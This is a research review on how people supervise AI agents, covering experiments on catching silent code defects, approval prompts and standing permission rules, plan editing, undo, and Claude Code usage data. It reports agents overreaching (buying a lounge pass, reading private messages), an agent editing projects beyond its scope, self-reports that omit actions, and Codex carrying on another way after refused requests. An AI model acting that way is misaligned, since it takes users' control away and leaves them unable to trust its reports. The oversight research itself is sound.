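Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught a silent defect. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Participants also spent longer on the defects they recognised (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes), though some of the extra time probably went into repairs. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably predicted who would find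 a defect.

### Failure signals and false signs of success

Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. This is good evidence that people notice an explicit failure signal, but the experiment made the signal hard to ignore. The comment described the problem, and participants couldn't continue until the checks passed. The visible failures were also cruder than the silent defects, since in many of them the code returned no result.

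A visible failure may also make people check the next task more carefully. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, most of it disappears after one success. In preliminary interviews with 12 other people, one recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it", and another described checking less once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

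Failure signals can also show users where to look. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a display that marks errors in a programming agent's run in red and lets the user start a new branch from an earlier step. In one example, a user went through three red errors and worked out how to correct them. Correcting some of them meant giving the agent write access, so a failure signal can lead a user to loosen another control. The red marks help with errors that software can detect, such as a failed command, but they wouldn't appear beside an invented aquarium price.

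A false sign of success seems to have the opposite effect. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment said that when the test cases and required checks had passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." The warning in the instructions did not prevent this. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so the passing result probably led them to stop too early more often than it kept them from checking at all. The experiment can't show how much the passing result suppressed checking, because no group received the same silent defects without one.

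Whether an indicator helps overall depends on how many errors it flags. Let s be the share of errors that trigger a failure signal. Let d₀ be the chance that a user finds an error when there is no indicator, and d₁ the chance that the user finds one behind a false tick. If users respond to every failure signal, the indicator increases the number of errors they find when

s + (1 − s)·d₁ > d₀

which is the same as s > (d₀ − d₁)/(1 − d₁).

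If d₁ is 0.39, as it was for the silent defects, and people would find 60% of errors with no indicator, then the indicator has to flag at least 34% of errors to avoid lowering detection. If it flags only 20%, users will find about 51% of errors. A green tick that appears every time the agent stops doesn't flag any errors, so it can only leave detection unchanged or make it worse. Developers could improve the indicator by making it flag more errors or state what it covers. A message such as "12 basic tests passed, refunds not tested" would have directed participants to the billing defect.

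Users also need to know whether the agent is still working, which is all that some status indicators show. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), eight participants had difficulty following the agent's ongoing work, including whether a computation was still running. One said, "Not sure if it kind of stuck somewhere." A user who can't tell may stop a run that is going well, or start it again and cause a second payment.

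The biologists also rated how much different kinds of information increased their trust. Plain-language explanations of how the agent had produced a result averaged 3.90, its code 3.62, and checks by an AI reviewer 3.11. The order is uncertain because each average comes from only eight to ten people, and the group varied between items. The ratings don't show which kind of information was most reliable.

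### Displayed effort

Many status indicators list completed steps, which gives an impression of hard work. Research on websites suggests that this impression can reassure people even when the result is the same. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built an imitation travel website that made people wait for a list of flights. Some of the 266 participants in the first experiment saw only a progress bar, while others also saw which sites the service was searching and the fares it was finding. Both groups received the same flights. Those who saw the work rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

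In a second experiment, people used two such websites, one that showed flights at once and one that showed the same flights after a wait. With a 60-second wait, 63% preferred the slow website when it showed its work, compared with 23% when it showed only a progress bar.

The information itself explains little of this. In a third experiment, some participants saw a list of about 100 websites before a 30-second wait with a progress bar. Compared with participants who watched the search, they believed the service had searched more sites but valued it less (4.49 vs. 5.13). Buell and Norton conclude that when people see the work, they think the service has made an effort for them, feel grateful, and value it more in return.

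A fourth experiment varied how many sites the service searched. The number had no significant effect on perceived value, and Buell and Norton found no significant sign that the benefit of showing the work depended on it. However, showing the work clearly raised the rating when the service searched 36 sites but not when it searched three, and a study of 116 people could easily miss a real difference between the two.

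The last experiment is the most relevant to agents, because it varied the quality of the result. A dating website showed participants a "perfect match" whose photograph was attractive, average or unattractive. When the photograph was unattractive, people who had waited 15 seconds and watched the search rated the service at 2.47, compared with 3.23 for those who had seen only a progress bar. Displaying effort therefore lowered ratings when people could see that the result was poor. But an agent's errors are often hard to see. A user who watches an agent archive 1,840 messages, one of which mattered, sees no poor result, so the display may leave only a good impression.

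The experiments in *The Labor Illusion* measured how people valued a service, not whether they checked its work, so they do not show that displayed effort makes users of agents less careful. In restaurants, showing work has improved it. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* reports that when food service customers and staff could see each other, customers' ratings of quality rose by 22.2% and service took 19.2% less time. Staff who could see the customers felt more appreciated, which probably explains part of the improvement. Software has no obvious equivalent, so showing users an agent's steps probably would not improve the agent's work in this way.

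### Finding errors outside the laboratory

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be with an agent that people had chosen to keep using. Half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study were wrong, and two thirds of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment contained a defect. People who expect errors look harder for them, so in everyday use they would probably find a smaller share of the errors than they did in these experiments.

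The change between the two rounds of the programming experiment supports this. Participants corrected 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after learning how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. They were no more likely to do extra checking (91% compared with 92%), but their checks more often addressed the task's requirements. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but one participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect "there might be a trap in the questions". So the 28% is probably a better guide to what an unsuspecting user would catch, though it comes from only 36 tasks.

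Other features of the experiments could have made detection rates lower than in real use. Nobody lost money or data by missing an error, and one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants explained that the tasks "felt low stakes". People also know more about their own mail and accounts than about a stranger's aquarium trip. But the participants' experience may have raised detection rates. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants all worked for a technology company and had used agents before, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could all read code. People without that experience might find a trace harder to follow.

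The experiments also used tasks in which an error did no harm before anyone found it, whereas a mistaken email or payment can.

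## Experiments with approval prompts, permission rules and reversible actions

Approval prompts and standing rules can stop a mistaken email or payment before it goes out. But in experiments, people often approved actions they had never asked for.

### Three ways of giving permission

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through one simulated day. The assistant dealt with an inbox and a calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. It took the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for what the user had requested, and the other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the task, such as attempts to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

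Thirty-four participants had to approve every action. For another 44, a language model had decided before the study that eight actions could run automatically and ten needed approval. The remaining 35 set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

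| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Without any controls, all seven overreach actions would have run, so each design gave some protection. Standing rules gave the least. In Yan's statistical model, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People completed 94.1% of the required actions when they approved each one and 96.9% with automated review, so the better blocking did not come from refusing everything.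 Completion was also high with standing rules.

The language model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, who approved them in 142 of 308 cases. All the overreach that ran under automated review therefore had a person's approval. Refusing everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven required actions, including the airport ride the user had asked for. This was a single set of decisions about one scripted day, so it is weak evidence of how well such a model would do elsewhere. Yan cites a stress test in which automated permission systems missed some actions they should have referred to a person.

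Automated review also reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but people weren't noticeably stricter about the ones that remained. They spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for people asked to approve every action, but they approved slightly more of the overreach. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the study can't show whether fewer prompts would help over weeks of use.

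### Why standing rules settled so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Because an "ask" rule leaves each decision to the user, most of the overreach still led to a prompt. Participants saw 199 such prompts and approved 133 of them, and 33 of the 35 participants approved at least one. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, bringing the total that ran to 148.

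They approved each of the seven actions more often than people in the other two groups did:

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Prompt from an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
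| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The percentages in the last column are too high for a fair comparison because they leave out people who chose "never" and would probably have refused. This can't explain the whole difference, because when all overreach actions are counted, including those the rules blocked or allowed automatically, the share that ran was 60% under standing rules and 40% when people approved each action.

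Haste doesn't seem to explain it either. People with standing rules spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, slightly longer than people who were asked to approve every action, though the second group also got easy prompts, such as one for searching the inbox. Setting the rules may have made participants feel protected and so more willing to approve, as in the other cases where a safety feature led people to take more risk. Yan's data can't confirm this or rule it out.

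Choosing "ask" was often reasonable, because a single answer for all spending, for example, would not have matched what participants wanted. Before the day began, all participants had judged two examples from each category, such as paying a small necessary fee and buying an extra nobody had requested. People who later set rules gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, and chose "ask" in 53 of those. But even when participants had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, they made that answer a rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

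The results for "never" show that a deny rule is most useful when the user can describe a class of actions that they practically never want. Every action in the private information category was overreach. Ten people chose "never" for it, and their rules blocked 20 overreach actions and no required ones. The other six "never" rules covered categories that mixed wanted and unwanted actions, and blocked 11 of each. Reading bank records may be a suitable class for many people, but "sending messages" is too broad, because an assistant that can't send anything can't answer an invitation.

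Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on the user's past decisions. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the software might offer to allow all messages to that colleague. But people approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that "ask" rules showed them, so software that learned from approvals would also propose rules that allow overreach. The user would have to confirm each proposed rule, but might do so as readily as they approved the actions.

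### Was the overreach harmful?

Yan measured whether participants stopped actions that went beyond the task, but these actions were not always harmful or unwelcome. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, probably because it seemed helpful. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32% among people who had to approve every action, 40% with automated review and 61% for prompts from "ask" rules. The gap between the designs remains, but a participant who agreed to $12 travel insurance may simply have wanted it.

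Participants sometimes approved kinds of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. An "ask" rule triggered a prompt about such an action in 56 cases, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and others may have been careless. The results were no closer to participants' earlier preferences when they set their own rules than when review was automated.

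The study has other limits. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and a typical session took about 11 minutes. Late in the study, Yan recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group, so assignment was no longer fully random. However, among the 94 people who remained from the initial random assignment, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25 points compared with approving every action and 19 compared with automated review. Only 16 of those 94 had standing rules. The designs also differed in several ways, including when people made decisions and how many actions each decision covered, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

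### Who decides what a rule covers

For the experiment, Yan sorted the actions into categories by hand. A real product would need software to work out that a tool called, say, "create_order" spends money. Yan built a program that does this by having a language model read each tool's name, description and expected inputs. Three people had independently labelled 120 tools for comparison. On the 100 tools not used to refine the model's instructions, the model identified the main type of action for 90% and the exact set of types for 69%. Keyword matching did worse on the full set of 120.

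Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This precaution did not catch most of the model's mistakes because the model was confident about them. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them inconsistent labels for the type of action.

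A plain-language rule of this kind is only partly an enforced control, because software outside the agent blocks the action but a language model determines whether the rule applies. The program also evaluates the tool, not the particular request, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a general-purpose tool from a dangerous one. Yan did not test the program against tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that it is too unreliable to serve as a security boundary by itself. For a few severe actions, such as permanent deletion, it would be safer to block specific tools by name as well.

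### Editing the plan and approving the steps

A prompt about a single action shows users little of the agent's overall plan. If users could correct that plan before the agent started, they might prevent several mistakes at once. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this idea with 248 people and a simulated assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, an early language model.

The experiment varied how much control participants had over planning and execution. Participants either accepted the assistant's plan unchanged or could add, delete, split and rewrite its steps. The assistant then either carried out the plan automatically or stopped at each step, where participants could let it proceed, give feedback or choose a different action. The combinations made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Everyone did the same six tasks, three of which began with a flawed plan and three with a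 good one.

The table gives the share of correct results:

| Task | Fully automatic | User approves steps | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card (flawed plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair (flawed plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
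| Book flights (good plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving users made no reliable difference on average, because it corrected some errors and introduced others. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant always missed one of them unless the participant split the step. About one in eight participants who could edit the plan got the right result. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing made the results worse.

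If editing rescues about 12% of the tasks that would otherwise fail, as in the currency task, and spoils about 15% of those that would otherwise succeed, as in the alarm task, it does more good than harm only when the agent would get fewer than about 44% of tasks right by itself. These rates come from the two tasks where editing had the clearest effects, so the threshold is only a rough guide. But it suggests that editing becomes less useful as agents improve, because more of the plans that users could spoil are already correct.

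Approving steps was more useful in the trip task, where the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. The share of correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when people could check and change each step, though most results were still wrong.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated in 50% or 51% of cases in all four groups. Half the initial plans were good, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored about the same. In the tasks that began with a good plan, 75% to 97% of participants had calibrated trust, compared with 3% to 27% in the tasks that began with a flawed one. Participants apparently trusted nearly every plan, whether or not they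 could edit it. One wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

This measure exaggerates the problem in some tasks. The researchers asked participants about the outcome but scored their answers against the quality of the plan. In the credit card task, the plan was flawed, yet the fully automatic assistant got the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was often justified. The currency task is a fairer test because its plan always failed unless someone changed it. In that task, only 11% to 27% of participants had calibrated trust.

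Calibrated trust in the execution did not improve either. It was between 64% and 66% in all four groups, excluding tasks in which participants had made the plan worse. People with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust was slightly less well calibrated. Experience may make people comfortable with agents without making them better at spotting the agents' errors.

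The tasks took place in a simulation, and participants earned only £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result. The study used GPT-3.5, which is far less capable than current models, so the success rates are out of date. People probably still tend to trust plausible plans, since newer models write more convincing ones.

### Preventing problematic actions and correcting them

Plans may also protect users by limiting what the agent tries to do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely the person had to be involved.

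The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more reliably than whether they corrected the ones they could see. The agent took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but users did not become correspondingly better at intervening when one occurred. In the loss formula, these strategies seem to have reduced the number of wrong actions, with less effect on d, the chance that users notice an error, or a, the chance that they act on it.

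This result is more encouraging about plans than those of He and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. A plan can keep an agent away from risky pages and purchases even if the user never improves it, and an agent can finish a task without any problematic action and still produce the wrong itinerary. If the benefit comes mainly from binding the agent to a plan, developers should make sure that the software enforces the plan, instead of relying on users to find faults in it.

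Interviews and comments from participants suggested that whether people intervened depended both on the controls they had and on whether a risky moment seemed to call for judgement. A stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't recognise that the agent is about to do something risky. Chen and colleagues conclude that involving people as much as possible is not enough, and that supervision should bring the critical decisions to their attention in time. No strategy scored best on every subjective rating, and trust differed most clearly between situations.

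### Which actions people want to approve

If users can't approve everything carefully, developers have to decide which actions deserve a prompt. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, looked at what users themselves want. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech did five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can send messages, edit files and run commands. After each task, they rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5:

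| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

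Trust was significantly lower in the email task than in three of the other four tasks, and the wish for approval was significantly higher than in all four. The agent sent the message without showing it first, and all 20 participants mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky. Some thought the email itself was good. One participant acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still expected it to wait for a review.

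Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", dissatisfaction with an agent for acting without permission rather than for doing the work badly. A milder form occurred when the agent saved the schedule as a file without saying so, which surprised eight participants. A visible action log would have dealt with that complaint without adding a prompt.

The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. Checking the assignment had the highest stakes, but its ratings resembled those of the low-stakes tasks. However, the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing material, so participants could check its answer before acting on it. They may have been responding to the difference between advice and action, so the study doesn't show how they would have felt if the agent had submitted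 the assignment itself.

The quality of the email may also explain some of the drop in trust, because participants rated it the least successful of the five results. It seems less likely to explain the strong wish for approval. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary reversibility, visibility and stakes independently. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and a version of OpenClaw that showed a draft before sending might have produced quite different ratings.

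Yan's results only partly fit this account. When participants had to approve every action, they were least willing to let the assistant post publicly about their travels. But 88% approved the call to the airport, which also involved another person and could not be undone. Permanently deleting a timesheet, which nobody else would notice, got the same 35% approval as the $12 insurance. People seem to weigh who will see an action and how harmless it looks, so a rule based on irreversibility alone would not match their choices.

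Users may also want a prompt but not use it well. After seeing an email go out without review, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. A preview could have helped them, but the study never gave them one, and Yan's participants approved much of what the prompts showed them. A preview of the actual email would give a user more to judge than a one-line description, and an experiment could test whether that reduces the number of bad messages sent.

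### Control as reassurance

Older research suggests that people value control partly for the feeling it gives them. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with settings for adjusting it, whether or not the settings worked. Psychologists would call a setting that doesn't work a placebo, since it reassures people without giving them any control.

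A small amount of real control can have a similar effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. He et al. draw on this research when they suggest that a sense of control makes people willing to work with an imperfect AI system. For forecasts, this can be good, because an algorithm that makes some errors may still do better than the person. But when an agent sends messages and spends money, a user who delegates more because they have slight control also exposes more to the agent's mistakes.

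Having control over an agent does not always reassure people. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, participants who could edit the plan were less confident in the plan, and those who could intervene in the execution were less confident in the execution. They also found the work more demanding. Their ratings on a standard questionnaire about trust in automation did not change significantly. Looking closely at a plan may remind people that it could be wrong, whereas a fully automatic assistant gives them no reason to think about it. Lower confidence would be useful if it helped people find errors, but in this experiment it mostly didn't.

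Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, and their ratings did not differ reliably between designs, although standing rules let through about 50% more overreach than approving every action. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar gap between perceived and effective oversight among programmers. Users' ratings of control would therefore have given a developer no reason to avoid the weakest design.

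Standing rules still reduced risk, blocking 40% of the overreach. The experiment had no group without controls, so it cannot show whether the rules also made users feel more in control. The results do show that felt control is a poor measure of protection. An "ask" rule is especially easy to misjudge because it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never" but prevents nothing unless the user refuses. Yan recommends that interfaces show users beforehand which actions an "ask" rule would return to them and how often.

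### The missing experiment on undo

A limited search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that gave undo to only some users of an agent and compared the two groups' trust, delegation or losses. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere. For now, claims that undo makes people delegate more, or makes delegation safer, rest on theory, engineering tests and indirect evidence.

The students' ratings of OpenClaw are indirect evidence of this kind. The students trusted the agent more with reversible tasks than with the email, but these were different tasks, and nobody added an undo function to any of them. Some participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* asked for an undo button while editing plans, but it would have reversed their own edits, much as in ordinary software, rather than the agent's actions.

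*Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a system that labels each action by its reversibility before it runs, using classes similar to those of Zhai and colleagues. Controlled tests confirmed several labels but also found exceptions, including one in Git and differences between web browsers. In replays of recorded sessions, a permission system that took account of exposure covered more of the risky actions but slightly increased the number of prompts for harmless ones. This increase counts against the hope that labelling actions as reversible will let agents interrupt users less. The paper does not claim that the system reduces harm in practice.

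It also lists what developers need before they can rely on undo as a reason to give an agent more freedom: the relevant earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested recovery path, protection for any work done since, and a boundary that keeps out irreversible external effects. An experiment on users should state which of these conditions its undo button meets, because otherwise a poor result could mean either that people didn't notice the errors or that the button didn't work.

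A useful experiment would compare at least three versions of the same agent. The first would have no undo, the second an undo button that restored files and held outgoing mail for a few minutes, and the third a button that restored only files. Participants would choose which tasks to hand over, and the researchers would plant errors in both files and messages. If people delegated as much mail with the limited button as with the fuller one, the limited button would be reassuring them about risks it didn't cover. The researchers could then test whether plainly stating the button's limits corrected this.

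The experiment would need to measure delegation fairly precisely, because in the theory section's worked example an increase of about 19% was enough to cancel the benefit of a weak undo button. If people hand over ten tasks on average, with a standard deviation of four, researchers need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

Yan suggests a variant worth including, in which a reversible action starts after a short countdown unless the user cancels it, and can still be undone afterwards. This would avoid a prompt for every action, but the action would go ahead if the user did nothing, whereas an unanswered prompt would block it. Going ahead is probably the better default for archiving a newsletter, but for a reply to another person, it would give a distracted user less protection than an ordinary prompt.

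## Observation of everyday use: how people treat prompts, logs and stop buttons

In experiments, people usually supervise an agent for about an hour, on tasks someone else chose. Usage records cover months of people's own work, but the companies that sell the agents hold most of these records. Anthropic has published detailed figures on Claude Code, but they mostly describe software developers, and the company is measuring its own product.

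### Almost every prompt gets a yes

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before changing files or running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. The difference could come from different users, tasks or periods, so it isn't good evidence of a trend.

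Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node script, which is almost as permissive as allowing everything, because a script can delete files or send data elsewhere. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

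Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. But an approval rate alone can't show this, because it also fits an agent that is usually right. In these three invented cases, users refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts, so the approval rate is always 97%:

| | Bad actions proposed | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Bad actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
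| Careful user, fairly reliable agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless user, unreliable agent | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |
| User who refuses the wrong things, very reliable agent | 10 | 1 | 29 | 9 |

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to know which actions were bad. Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

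This is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing them. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, but they saw only 18 prompts and supervising the assistant was their whole task. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else, as users of agents normally are, but they weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The decline over a session probably reflects fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

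### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced Claude Code users give the agent full automatic approval more often, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

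Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the figures also fit less encouraging explanations. Users who have turned off prompts can no longer refuse individual actions beforehand, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Their turns may also be longer. If they last twice as long, interrupting 9% of them is no more frequent per minute than interrupting 5% of the shorter ones. People who found the agent unreliable may also have quit long before their 750th session.

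Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct the agent or give it missing information in only about 3% of turns.

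A stop button also only helps if someone is watching. The median turn took about 45 seconds, short enough to watch, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they did not.

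Claude Code often stops by itself to ask for clarification. It did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to ask for approval or confirmation. These questions can catch a misunderstanding early even if nobody is watching, but they don't help when the model is confident and wrong.

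Figures from another company, Jellyfish Research, point in a similar direction. Its *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage data from companies with records of their code changes. It classes supervision as low when a person is active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of turns in the bottom 90% by length and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. But a turn in this study runs from one human input to the next, so a long turn will almost always contain little human activity. Someone who silently reads the trace for an hour would also count as barely supervising. Jellyfish Research notes that it cannot tell from its data whether a user was interrupting the agent or adding context.

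### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents. Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

At this rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a month, as in the theory section's example, would take about eight irreversible ones. A person could carefully review that few if software can identify them. Without review, they could cause a serious loss.

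The 0.8% may be too low for agents that handle mail or buy things, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control can reverse many changes. Claude also classified each call separately, so it could not account for the combined effect of a sequence of calls. Some calls came from tests with no real consequences. Anthropic warns that averages like these can hide a small number of riskier uses.

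### Corrections that appear in the conversation

Counting cases of *misalignment* between developers and agents could measure errors more directly than counting approvals or interruptions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 real sessions, uses the word for visible breakdowns that need correction or repair. In an instruction misalignment, the agent doesn't correctly do what the developer explicitly asked. In an intention misalignment, it fails to work out what the developer meant. If a developer asks an agent to remove the old tests, for example, leaving half of them in place would be an instruction misalignment, and removing old tests that are still in use would be an intention misalignment.

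The study counts a misalignment only if the developer corrects the agent or objects in the conversation. It misses errors that developers never notice, as well as those they respond to by fixing or discarding the code without comment. Because every case in the data is one that a developer caught, the data can't show what share of errors developers catch. If the number of cases fell from one year to the next, agents might have improved, or developers might have stopped looking for errors.

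The definition also excludes failures in work the agent started on its own initiative, such as reorganising code nobody had asked it to touch. This makes sense for a study of how well agents follow instructions, but it leaves out actions that matter for assessing risk, including many that Yan would call overreach.

### What practitioners say they do

Interviews and surveys can reveal checks that leave no record, though people may misremember them or describe them too favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited people through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views about agents.

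Fewer than half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that the prompts were all similar and added, "So after that, I stopped caring." Deadlines also made people less careful, and another interviewee described reading nothing when a job was due in three hours.

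In the survey, 70.1% of respondents said they supervise an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, and 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it depends on recognising the risk in advance. A request to run a clean-up script may look routine even if the script deletes the only copy of a file.

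Respondents could choose more than one way of supervising an agent. About 69% interrupt, redirect or stop it while it works, 52% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits beforehand, and 40% let it run with little monitoring. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so many people probably change their approach from task to task.

Most respondents (57.9%) wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and two thirds said they already looked at logs or traces. But 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or read only part of it because of time, fatigue or the amount of text.

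Respondents were also more confident than the interviewees. Seventy-three percent thought they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Yet 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. That doubt is useful if it leads people to check the files, because agents' self-reports often omit actions.

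After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits behind the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. For example, a person might refuse a command that reads a password file and also want to forbid any other way of getting the password.

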